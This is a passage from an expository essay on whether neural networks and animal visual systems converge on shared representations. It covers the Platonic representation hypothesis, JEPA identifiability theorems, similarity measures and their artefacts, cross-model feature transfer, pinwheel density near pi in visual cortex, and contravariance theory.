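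They suggest making small changes to the data, the starting weights or the architecture, and checking whether the effective features and their order of importance change smoothly or radically. They think special cases, such as the Gaussian process at infinite width, could be starting points for a theory of more realistic networks.

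## Why do deeper representations agree, and how far do they?

Units in later layers combine the outputs of many earlier ones, so they have no simple grid of pixel weights to compare with a Gabor function. Two networks can also spread the same information across their units in different ways. Researchers therefore usually compare how whole layers arrange a set of inputs. A layer represents each input as a list of activations, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. Two layers are similar if they place the same inputs close together.

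### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a network trained on either may recover something of that world. Huh and colleagues expect representations to agree more as networks get larger and learn more tasks.

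They describe a representation $f$ by its kernel,

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle,$$

which is the inner product of the points for two inputs. Rotating all the points leaves the kernel unchanged, so two networks can have the same kernel even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. It is also possible to compare a vision model with a language model this way, by giving one a set of pictures and the other their captions.

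Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, one lists the $k$ closest inputs in each representation and calculates what fraction the two lists share. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations score about 1%. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the inner products at once. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two representations, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted, its linear form is

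$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^TY\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^TX\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^TY\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries.

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose one network places six words along a line, with dog and wolf at 0 and 1, car and lorry at 10 and 11, and apple and pear at 20 and 21. A second network swaps the positions of the vehicles and the fruit. Every word keeps its nearest neighbour, so overlap, which measures local agreement, is 100% for $k=1$. CKA is only 0.25 because it mostly measures the global layout, which has changed.

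Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar neighbourhoods. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

Deeper representations may agree partly because networks face shared constraints. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a model that must do many tasks. Larger networks can also compute more functions, so two large networks are more likely to both be able to reach the best one. These arguments make convergence plausible, but they don't determine what the common representation is or how similar two networks must become.

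### When must two learners agree?

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the data-generating process and the training objective together determine a representation up to a simple transformation, such as a rotation. Under those conditions, two learners that share the process and the objective must learn the same representation, up to that transformation. This is the strongest form of the shared-constraints explanation because it specifies which constraints are sufficient and derives the agreement from them.

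Several recent theorems concern joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give similar representations to both members of a positive pair, such as two photographs of one scene. Giving every input the same representation would achieve this trivially, so a second term in the objective prevents it. One version requires the representation to be white and have mean 0.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that one kind of JEPA recovers the variables behind the data up to a rotation. *DSReg* (2026) points out that this result requires the world's variables to be Gaussian, and that each learned variable may still be a mixture of several true ones. The Gaussian assumption matters, since JEPAs in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) learned distorted representations when the distribution imposed on them did not match the world's geometry.

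Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a theorem about learners that receive different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. They assume the following:

1. The world has a finite number of states $z$, each with a probability $p(z)$.
2. Each kind of data, $m$, turns a state into an observation $g_m(z)$, and different states give different observations.
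3. The positive pairs relate the same states in every kind of data. That is, the probability $\pi(z,z')$ that a pair joins states $z$ and $z'$ is the same for pictures and text.
4. Each network reaches the global minimum of its average loss.
5. That minimum is unique up to a rotation.

There is then a single representation of the world, $h$, such that every trained network $f_m$ satisfies

$$f_m(g_m(z))=Q_m\,h(z)$$

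for some rotation (or reflection) $Q_m$. The proof is short. Since each observation corresponds to exactly one state, a network that processes pictures is equivalent to a function of states, and so is one that processes text. The positive pairs are the same, so both networks minimize the same loss over the same functions. If the solution is unique up to a rotation, both must find it.

The last assumption does most of the work. For white representations, Balestriero and LeCun derive it from the matrix

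$$K_{zz'}=\frac{\pi(z,z')}{\sqrt{p(z)\,p(z')}}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to a constant function, which the network cannot use because its coordinates have mean 0. A network with $k$ coordinates learns the next $k$ eigenvectors. The solution is unique up to a rotation if the last eigenvalue the network uses is larger than the next one.

Take a world with four equally likely states, the seasons. Suppose half of all positive pairs join two observations of the same season and the other half join neighbouring seasons. Then

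$$K=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&1\\1&2&1&0\\0&1&2&1\\1&0&1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has the same pattern as the covariance matrix of the four-pixel ring, and therefore the same waves as eigenvectors. The eigenvalues are 1, ½, ½ and 0. A network with two coordinates learns the two waves with eigenvalue ½, which put the seasons at the corners of a square, in order. A network trained on photographs and one trained on diary entries would learn the same square, possibly turned or reflected.

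With only one coordinate, the guarantee fails because the two waves are equally good solutions. One network might separate winter and spring from summer and autumn, while another separates spring and summer from autumn and winter. The two representations are uncorrelated, even though both networks have solved the same problem perfectly.

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) shows that a much worse tie between eigenvalues occurs in the theorem's motivating example, where a positive pair consists of two observations of one scene. If every observation determines its state, both members of a pair have the same state, so $K$ is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are 1. Any white function of the state then minimizes the loss. With 60 states and eight coordinates, the set of solutions has 436 dimensions, and rotations account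 for only 28 of them. Two networks can both minimize the loss and still learn uncorrelated representations.

Li's objection doesn't make the theorem false, since the formal statement also allows pairs that join different but related states, as in the seasons example. But it does mean that calling pictures and text "two views of one scene" is not enough to apply the theorem. One also has to explain why both relate the same states with the same probabilities.

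Real captions avoid this tie because one caption can fit many scenes, and Li shows that this kind of ambiguity can make the solution unique again. However, captions and pictures leave out different information, so the two networks no longer solve the same problem and the theorem no longer guarantees that they agree.

### Do shared pairs make networks agree more?

Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments exactly meets the theorem's assumptions. They tested a weaker prediction, that text and vision networks should agree more when their positive pairs relate the same things. They trained text networks on the same texts with three objectives. The first paired different descriptions of the same image, the second paired two corrupted copies of one text, and the third predicted the next token (a word or part of a word), as language models do.

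The largest experiment used texts from 940 million web images. The comparison was with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, on pictures and captions from Wikipedia:

| Text network | Parameters | Ten nearest neighbours shared with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Different descriptions of one image | 109 million | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5, a language model | 72 billion | 15.4% |
| Text side of CLIP, trained on image–text pairs | — | 12.4% |
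| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 11.1% |
| Corrupted copies of one text | 109 million | 8.8% |
| Chance | — | 1.0% |

So the choice of pairs more than doubled the agreement, with the same texts and network size. This favours the shared-constraints explanation, because the objective clearly still affected the representations. The comparison with Qwen2.5 is less fair because an image captioner had written two of the three descriptions of each image, so the texts already contained information from the pictures. In a smaller experiment, replacing those captions with a paraphrase made from text alone lowered the overlap from 10.7% to 6.0%.

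An experiment with video clips avoided generated captions and varied the training pairs for both the vision and text networks. The two networks shared 6.7% of their neighbours when the vision network learned from pairs of different frames of a clip and the text network learned from pairs of different human captions of it. The overlap was 5.9% when only the text network used such pairs, 4.3% when only the vision network did, and 3.9% when neither did. But DINOv2, which learned by pairing crops of a single photograph, agreed more with a vision network trained on crops of one frame (14.4%) than with one trained on different frames (13.2%). Agreement therefore depends on whether the two networks learn from similar pairs, as well as on whether the pairs are informative.

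### Which dimensions do vision networks share?

These theorems describe complete agreement, but surveys of existing networks find that some dimensions are shared and others are specific to one network. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) examined more than 200,000 principal components from the layers of vision networks. For each component, they measured how accurately a linear combination of each other network's activations could predict it on new images, then averaged these scores. They also tried to predict each component from brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs.

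They applied this to 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds, 19 with different architectures and nine with different training tasks. The results were similar in all three groups. Most components scored near zero, meaning they were specific to one network. A small set was common to nearly all the networks in a group, and these components were also the best predicted from activity in human visual cortex. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain.

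Untrained networks also shared some components, because passing photographs through random filters leaves regularities in the output, but the brain scans predicted these components much less well than the ones trained networks shared. Networks can therefore agree without learning, and agreement with the brain is a useful second test.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked what the shared dimensions represent and why some models have more of them. For each of 162 models, they measured how similar the second-to-last layer's representations were for every pair of 22,248 object photographs. They then approximated each model's similarities with 50 dimensions, giving every photograph a value of zero or more on each. They matched these dimensions one to one between models and scored how consistently each one reappeared,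 with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically gave 0.84. People then looked at the photographs with the highest values on each dimension and judged what it represented. Among the most widely shared dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by meaning, such as animals or food, sometimes together with appearance. People could not interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions.

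More surprisingly, the usual differences between models did not explain how universal their dimensions were. A model's average universality score had almost no correlation with its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08). Architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet. It also didn't matter whether models had trained on the standard version of ImageNet or a much larger one, or which of seven web-scale datasets a group of otherwise identical models had used.

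This looks like what the fixed-point explanation predicts, with architecture and size as irrelevant directions and the shared dimensions belonging to the fixed point. But shared constraints could also explain the agreement, because the models may differ less than they seem to. Nearly all of them learned from large collections of photographs of everyday scenes, usually with objectives that developers chose because they help with object recognition. If these few constraints cause the agreement, varying everything else should not change it.

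Narrower comparisons support this reply. Mahner and colleagues examined 25 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs but for different tasks. Networks trained to recognize objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise from images had the fewest. The kind of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in this group, and all these networks scored well below the typical model. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of networks trained on varied objects.

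Some of the comparisons with no significant effect were also small. One covered nine models trained on images alone, on images and text, or with both kinds of objective. The objective explained an estimated 38% of the variation, but with so few models, an effect of that size could have arisen by chance, so the result is weak evidence that the objective doesn't matter.

The fixed-point explanation also has problems. It predicts that irrelevant differences between models shrink, but the dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its table of similarities as the universal ones did. If the flow ran from earlier to later layers, later layers should also have fewer model-specific dimensions, but Chen and Bonner found roughly the same mix of the two kinds at every depth. Neither result rules out a flow in some other direction, though no one has proposed one that predicts the model-specific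 dimensions.

### Shared features in language models

Shared features are easier to trace to a particular statistic in language, because words can be counted. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. A language model assigns each number a vector, called its embedding. A Fourier transform of the embeddings in numerical order shows which periodic patterns they contain. It had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 for every model the team examined, including transformers (the usual design for language models), several non-transformer designs and simple word-embedding methods.

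The same peaks appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, so they show only that the embeddings reflect frequency. Fu and colleagues then tested for a more useful feature, whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, scored 78. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored at chance even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

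They explain the difference with a theorem. A peak at period 10 means that numbers with different last digits have different average embeddings. But a classifier can identify the last digit only if the embeddings within each group also lie close together in the direction that separates the averages. If they vary widely in that direction, the groups overlap, however large the peak.

When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the transformer's score fell to chance. When they moved sequences of numbers into unrelated passages, the score fell to 29. The readable feature therefore depends on which numbers occur with which words and with one another. It also depends on the optimizer and the architecture. A different optimizer lowered the transformer's score to 72, and adding connections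 that skip layers allowed the LSTM to learn the feature.

The result was even clearer for networks trained only on arithmetic. For numbers of up to nine digits, the text format splits each number into groups of three digits, so the network has to add modulo 1,000. Networks trained with either of two optimizers learned nearly perfect last-digit features. When every number fitted into a single group, the task did not require modular arithmetic, and the features varied with the optimizer and the random seed. These details were unimportant only when the task left the network little freedom, which is hard to reconcile with a renormalization-group flow that erases them in general.

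Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the shape of a shared representation from word counts. Language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. Karkada and colleagues explain both by a symmetry in how often words occur near each other:

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,C(|x_i-x_j|),$$

where $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $x_i$ is the word's position in time. The function $C$ depends only on the interval between them, so January and March are related in the same way as June and August.

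Simple word-embedding methods learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from these probabilities. For months, the symmetry makes the eigenvectors waves, just as translation symmetry makes the principal components of images waves. A sine and a cosine with a period of one year place the months on a circle, and shorter waves add ripples. If $C$ falls exponentially, the amplitude of the wave with $n$ cycles per year is proportional to

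$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the range of the correlation in units of six months. With $\sigma=1$, the second wave has 52% of the amplitude of the first and the third has 35%. The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

The circle also survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months. They attribute this to redundancy in the data. Many other words also vary with the time of year, so each month's place in the calendar can still be inferred from its relation to those words. A fixed-point explanation might treat the removed sentences as an irrelevant detail, which is a less specific reason.

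Similar geometry doesn't show that one model can use another's representation. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in 12 language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. For example, they gave one model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its internal state at the word "Germany" with another model's state at "France". Before the swap, they rotated the second model's state and multiplied it by a single scale factor. The transfer succeeded if the first model then answered "Paris".

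They fitted each rotation on fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on subjects that did not appear in those facts. Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when they inserted the model's own state for "France". Random and shuffled rotations reached at most 2.2%. Going through a third model kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's success rate, which suggests that the models share one structure rather than each pair matching separately.

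A rotation works better than theory would suggest. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction determines a representation at best up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch some directions and shrink others. Yet more flexible maps rarely did better than a rotation. This may be partly because the flexible maps overfit a small set of facts, but similar architectures and training methods may also produce similar scales. Cheng and colleagues tested only facts that both models knew, so a high success rate doesn't imply that the two models' representations agree on everything else.

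### How much depends on the measure?

Many claims about convergence rest on similarity scores that increase with model size, and some of that increase is an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two causes. The first is that wider representations score higher by chance. If two representations are independent Gaussian noise with $d$ units each and the comparison uses $n$ inputs, their linear CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. In the comparison between vision and language models, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8, which would give scores from 0.16 to 0.89 for pure noise. Real representations vary mainly in a few directions, so their baseline is lower. The second cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers give more chances of a high score.

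Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its pictures no longer matched the other's captions. They repeated the whole analysis many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and language-model performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence on distances or on the global layout. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

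The negative half of that conclusion is less secure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. The contrast between local and global agreement may also be too simple. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), alignment weakened at both scales as the test required closer agreement between similarities.

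A high CKA score may not reflect learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made the models less alike on that measure. The paper attributes the high starting value to shared architecture, though Gröger and colleagues' results suggest that part of it could come from the measure. Untrained vision networks, however, scored close to the minimum in Mahner and colleagues' survey. There is therefore no single answer to how similar two networks are, and a convergence claim needs a chance baseline and a comparison with untrained networks.

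### Where networks and visual cortex diverge

Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, with a correlation of 0.74. This is evidence that networks and brains share something beyond edge detectors, but it doesn't show how much of the brain's representation they share.

Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, collects evidence that a large gap remains between networks and brains. Networks account for only about half of the variance in the responses of inferior temporal neurons, and this figure has hardly changed in ten years. He cites Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), who found that vision models with more than about 70% accuracy on image classification predicted these neurons less well than weaker models did. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) found that as training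 data increased, models kept getting closer to human behaviour, but their match to neural activity levelled off.

Muzellec and Kar (2026), whom Mineault discusses, found it harder to predict network units from neurons than neurons from network units, so the networks have dimensions that the recorded neurons lack. Mineault argues that this is consistent with the small set of shared dimensions Chen and Bonner found, because their method emphasizes high-variance directions. A network can share those directions with the brain and still have many dimensions of its own that each contribute little variance.

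He suggests that some of the private dimensions are fragile features, which help on the training task but don't generalize well. Muzellec and Kar support this with their finding that neurons predicted networks better if the networks had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. If that is right, brains and ordinary networks differ in these dimensions because they face different demands for robustness, and making those demands more alike brings the representations closer. Larger networks and broader data alone have not brought them closer, although the Platonic hypothesis suggests they should.

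## What do animal visual systems say about convergent evolution and physical universality?

In convergent evolution, lineages with different origins develop similar features, usually because they face similar problems. But two species may also share a feature because they inherited it from a common ancestor, as humans and bats inherited the same arm bones, or because their tissues grow in ways that tend to produce it, whether or not it is useful.

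A feature shared by many species is good evidence that the problem favours it only if it evolved separately. If a hundred species inherited it from one ancestor, evolution may have produced it only once.

Convergence usually depends on something inherited. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 LessWrong post that applies convergent evolution to neural networks, gives the example of the backbone, which evolved only once and is shared by sharks and dolphins. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without a backbone, and their bodies are very different from those of sharks and dolphins.

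### Oriented cells in mammals and birds

Cats and monkeys both have oriented cells in V1, but they also inherited V1 itself from a common ancestor, so this similarity is weak evidence of convergence. More distant mammals have the same problem. Jung, Almasi and colleagues (2022), in *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*, recorded from 195 cells in the V1 of tammar wallabies, whose lineage separated from that of cats about 160 million years ago. They estimated each cell's filters from its responses to random noise and compared the results with earlier recordings from cats:

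| Type of cell | Wallaby | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, not oriented | 24% | 29% |
| One oriented filter | 43% | 47% |
| Several filters, oriented | 33% | 24% |

The simplest explanation is that both species kept what their common ancestor had. Even so, oriented cells were probably useful in both lineages, or at least not enough of a burden for selection to remove them.

Birds are a better test. Pettigrew and Konishi reported in 1976 that the barn owl's visual Wulst, a region near the top of the forebrain, contains neurons that are selective for orientation and respond to both eyes. The last common ancestor of owls and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and the two groups combine the signals from their eyes by different routes. In cats and monkeys, some fibres from each eye stay on the same side of the brain while the rest cross over. In owls, practically all the fibres cross,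 and the signals from the two eyes meet only after a second crossing on the way to the forebrain. So owls and mammals almost certainly evolved this binocular circuit separately.

It is less certain that birds and mammals evolved orientation selectivity separately. *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits?* (Schmidt and Wolf, 2021) lists localized, oriented receptive fields in fishes and reptiles as well as birds and mammals. In goldfish, the cells are in the optic tectum, which is part of the midbrain, so they can't belong to an inherited version of V1. But some selectivity could be older than any of these circuits, since some animals already have orientation-selective cells in the retina. The owl is good evidence that different forebrain circuits can produce oriented binocular cells, but it only suggests that orientation selectivity had several origins.

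### What counts as ancestry for a network?

Networks can literally inherit features. If a developer starts with an existing network's weights and trains it further, the two networks should not count as independent discoveries of an edge detector.

Separately trained networks can still have a common ancestry in their design. Most vision networks in these comparisons use small filters, similar nonlinearities, gradient descent and photographs prepared in similar ways. AlexNet and ResNet are therefore more like a cat and a wallaby, which are both mammals, than a cat and an owl, which are more distantly related. Convolutional networks also descend from the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's account of V1, so they share local filters with V1 partly because he copied that feature.

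Shared photographs are harder to classify because a shared environment helps produce convergent evolution, but people chose what to photograph and which pictures to keep. *An Ontology of Representations*, another LessWrong essay, argues that AI systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it. If so, the systems' agreement may not extend to a learner with different senses or a different way of collecting data.

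Untrained networks help measure the effect of ancestry, because any agreement between them must come from their design, their input or the measure of similarity. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner found that the best untrained convolutional networks predicted activity in early visual cortex nearly as well as a trained AlexNet. For filters, the closest counterparts to the owl's independent evolution are sparse coding and independent component analysis, which use neither labels nor convolution. But even these methods aren't fully independent, because their designers were trying to explain V1.

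### Pinwheels and the number π

Biologists have argued for universality in the physicist's sense in one case, the arrangement of V1 cells by preferred orientation. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, a 2026 review, recounts Hubel and Wiesel's finding that cells along a vertical track through cat V1 prefer similar orientations. Optical imaging later showed that the preferred orientation changes smoothly across the surface. Around certain points, all the orientations are arranged like the vanes of a pinwheel.

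The column spacing $\Lambda$ is the distance between neighbouring regions that prefer the same orientation. The pinwheel density $\rho$ is the average number of pinwheel centres in an area of $\Lambda^2$. It has no units, so we can compare it across animals whose columns differ in size.

Kaschube and colleagues (2010), in *Universality in the evolution of orientation columns in the visual cortex*, found that pinwheel density is close to π in ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small primates). In a 2008 conference abstract, *Quantitative universality and non-local interactions in neural pattern formation*, they reasoned that if a system of many strongly interacting parts obeys universal quantitative laws, general mathematical principles should explain it better than a detailed description of the parts.

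They explained the number with a class of models in which the map organizes itself through interactions between cells. One can describe the map by a complex number at each point $x$ of the cortex,

$$z(x)=r(x)\,e^{2i\theta(x)},$$

where $\theta$ is the preferred orientation and $r$ is the strength of the preference. The 2 is there because a stripe turned by 180 degrees is the same stripe. At a pinwheel centre, every orientation meets and $z=0$.

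The models differ in their equations for how $z$ develops, but they share these assumptions:

1. Shifting the whole map across the cortex makes no difference to how it develops.
2. Rotating the map makes no difference either.
3. Adding the same angle to every preferred orientation makes no difference.
4. Interactions over distances longer than the column spacing dominate.

When the pattern first emerges, the stable maps are approximately sums of $n$ waves that all have wavelength $\Lambda$ and run in evenly spaced directions:

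$$z(x)=A\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{i(\pm k_j\cdot x+\phi_j)}.$$

Longer-range interactions give more waves. A single wave produces parallel bands with no pinwheels. When many waves have varied directions and random phases $\phi_j$, $z$ is roughly Gaussian at each point, by the central limit theorem.

We can then count the zeros. Suppose the real and imaginary parts of $z$ each have variance 1, and let $k=2\pi/\Lambda$. The average number of zeros per unit area is the probability density at $z=0$, which is $1/2\pi$, multiplied by the average factor by which the map from cortex to $z$ stretches areas, which is $k^2/2$. Therefore

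$$\rho=\Lambda^2\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{k^2}{2}=\pi.$$

The result does not depend on the phases or the exact form of the interactions. This is closer to universality in physics than any existing account of the features that networks learn, because symmetry defines the class and a calculation gives a number that experimenters can check. It still isn't a renormalization-group explanation, because the calculation relies on symmetry and on the pattern being close to its onset, and has no coarse-graining step.

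The match with π is also weaker evidence for these particular models than it seems, because any map that mixes many waves of one wavelength in all directions, with random phases, has the same pinwheel density, however it developed. A random map with a range of wavelengths has a higher density, for example about 3.42 if $k$ varies by 30% around its mean.

Not every self-organizing model produces a realistic map, though. *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps* analyses models in which the orientation map develops together with a map of which eye drives each cell. One solution is a regular crystal containing pinwheels around which every orientation appears twice, which experimenters had not seen.

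### Does the density depend on size?

Meng, Tanaka and Poon (2012), in a *Comment* on the original paper, conjectured that pinwheel density increases with body and brain size. If they were right, the agreement on π would be partly due to which species the researchers happened to compare. Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012), in their *Response to comment*, replied that their data covered a 40-fold range of body sizes and did not support the conjecture. They accepted that size can constrain the evolution of the visual cortex, but not that it determines the layout.

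Later measurements mostly support the reply. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture of the Visual Cortex* (Schottdorf and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the original data, which included 82 experiments on normally reared ferrets, 26 on tree shrews and only nine on galagos, and added 13 hemispheres from cats. Pinwheel density did not differ significantly from π in any of the four species. *Orientation Preference Maps in Microcebus murinus Reveal Size-Invariant Design Principles* (Ho, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reported imaging of the mouse lemur, a 60-gram primate. Its pinwheel density was about the same as that of macaques, which weigh more than a hundred times as much.

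The following values come from Ho and colleagues for the primates and from Jung and colleagues for the cat and wallaby:

| Species | Column spacing (mm) | Pinwheel density |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse lemur | 0.54 | 3.16 |
| Galago | 0.69 | 3.33 |
| Macaque | 0.70 | 3.24 |
| Cat | 1.10 | 3.09 |
| Wallaby | 1.43 | 2.62 |

Ho and colleagues also measured the distance from each pinwheel to its nearest neighbour. A chance match on pinwheel density would not guarantee a match on this distance. The average was 0.357 column spacings in mouse lemurs and 0.349 in macaques, compared with a predicted 0.359.

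The wallaby is the exception. The six animals had densities from 1.95 to 2.97, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.2 to 3.0 for the mean, so π lies outside it. The sample is small, but the shape of the maps suggests a reason. In the part of V1 that handles peripheral vision, the orientation regions formed long bands, whereas the models assume that no direction across the cortex is special. In a random map of one wavelength, the density is

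$$\rho=2\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the share of the squared wavenumber along one axis. It equals π when $p=0.5$ and falls to 2.5 when $p=0.8$. The four peripheral maps averaged 2.53. So the wallaby doesn't refute the theory, but it does limit the theory to animals whose maps have the assumed symmetry. It would be more convincing if the theory could predict which animals those are.

### Rodents, and the history of the maps

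Rodents and rabbits have orientation-selective cells but no pinwheels. Cells with different preferences are mixed together in a salt-and-pepper layout, with some small clusters of similar cells. Brain size doesn't explain the lack of pinwheels. According to Schmidt and Wolf, the agouti, a large rodent active by day, has a V1 of 320 square millimetres and no orientation map, while the mouse lemur has a map in a V1 of only 48 square millimetres. They count Meng and colleagues' proposal among those that wrongly predicted pinwheels in the agouti.

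The distribution of cells across the retina is a better predictor of whether a species has pinwheels. Ibbotson and Jung (2020), in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*, discuss this distribution, ancestry and other possible causes. In the species that Jung and colleagues compared, pinwheels were absent when output cells were less than four times as dense at the retina's centre as at its edge, and present when the ratio was above seven. But every species in the low group was a rodent or a rabbit, so ancestry predicts pinwheels just as well.

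Researchers disagree about which layout came first. Schmidt and Wolf find it plausible that the common ancestor of these mammals had a salt-and-pepper layout and that pinwheels evolved independently in several groups. Jung and colleagues suggest that pinwheels may be ancestral and that the ancestor of rodents and rabbits lost them. Their account requires only one loss, while the alternative requires separate gains in at least marsupials, the primate group and the group that contains carnivores. The barn owl's Wulst also has an orientation map, although the pigeon's doesn't. The owl probably evolved its map independently, which makes repeated origins among mammals more plausible.

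A density near π can't show whether animals inherited these maps or evolved them separately because, if the models are right, maps with the assumed symmetries will have about that density either way. Ancestry or selection would explain why an animal has a map, and the models would explain why maps that differ in detail have the same density.

### The layout is not the receptive field

None of this explains Gabor-like filters. The variable $z$ records only a cell's preferred orientation and how strong the preference is. Two cells could have the same $z$ even if one receptive field had a single broad stripe and the other had five narrow ones. The models assume orientation selectivity and then predict where the cells lie.

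Species can have similarly tuned visual neurons without having similar maps. Agoutis, which are rodents, have cells only slightly less selective for orientation and spatial frequency than those of cats, but arrange them quite differently. Similar maps could also be made of cells whose receptive fields have different shapes.

An ordinary convolutional layer also has nothing comparable to a pinwheel, because it applies every filter at every position and stores the filters in an arbitrary order. The best biological case for physical universality therefore concerns a property that these networks don't have.

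### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) give a reason to expect the features themselves to converge. They argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that solve the same hard task are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle because the variety of solutions decreases as the constraints become stronger. For networks of a given size, there may be many ways to tell black images from white ones but far fewer ways to recognize a thousand kinds of object.

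The original argument was informal, but Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned part of it into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's activity into another's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match except for a rescaling. Weak alignment allows rotations, which many theories of feature learning leave undetermined. Their theorems show when a nonlinearity rules out these rotations.

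Suppose a layer computes $z_1$ and $z_2$, sets negative values to zero, and passes a weighted sum to the next layer. The slope of this sum changes abruptly along the lines $z_1=0$ and $z_2=0$. If another network has the same representation rotated by 45 degrees, its slope changes along $z_1=z_2$ and $z_1=-z_2$ instead. No linear map applied afterwards can move these lines. So if the two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the nonlinearity, the units that produce these lines have to match.

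The theorem for two adjacent layers is

$$\text{fraction of matched units}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the first network's layer and $m$ is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity the task requires at a given level of performance. If a layer has 64 units and the task requires 48, at least 75% must match. If it requires only eight, the guarantee falls to 12.5%. This makes the idea of a hard task precise, although $m$ would be difficult to calculate for recognizing photographs.

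Yamins and Nayebi also proved that if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and contain no redundant units, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned for all but a negligible set of weights. They conclude that convergent evolution between networks and brains is "probably inevitable", provided that real systems are close enough to having no redundant units and that learning doesn't lead them to the exceptional weights. They leave both assumptions for future work.

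Minimality is a doubtful assumption for ordinary networks. Redman, Wang and colleagues found local receptive fields after removing more than 97% of a network's weights. V1 also has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. The theorem about earlier layers assumes that the last layers already agree, so it doesn't show that two learners with the same accuracy must agree. For a brain, it isn't clear which activity should count as the last layer.

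The evidence on harder tasks is mixed. Random early filters reduced AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet much more than they reduced the accuracy of deep VGG networks on CIFAR-10. This fits the idea that a harder task leaves less freedom, though the architectures differed too. But Linsley, Feng and Serre found that the most accurate object-recognition models are not the best at predicting the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area. Perhaps recognizing objects in photographs is hard enough but is not the task that shaped those neurons.

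The contravariance principle is a version of the shared-constraints explanation, because it attributes agreement to a task that excludes most alternatives.

### Where the evolutionary analogy fails

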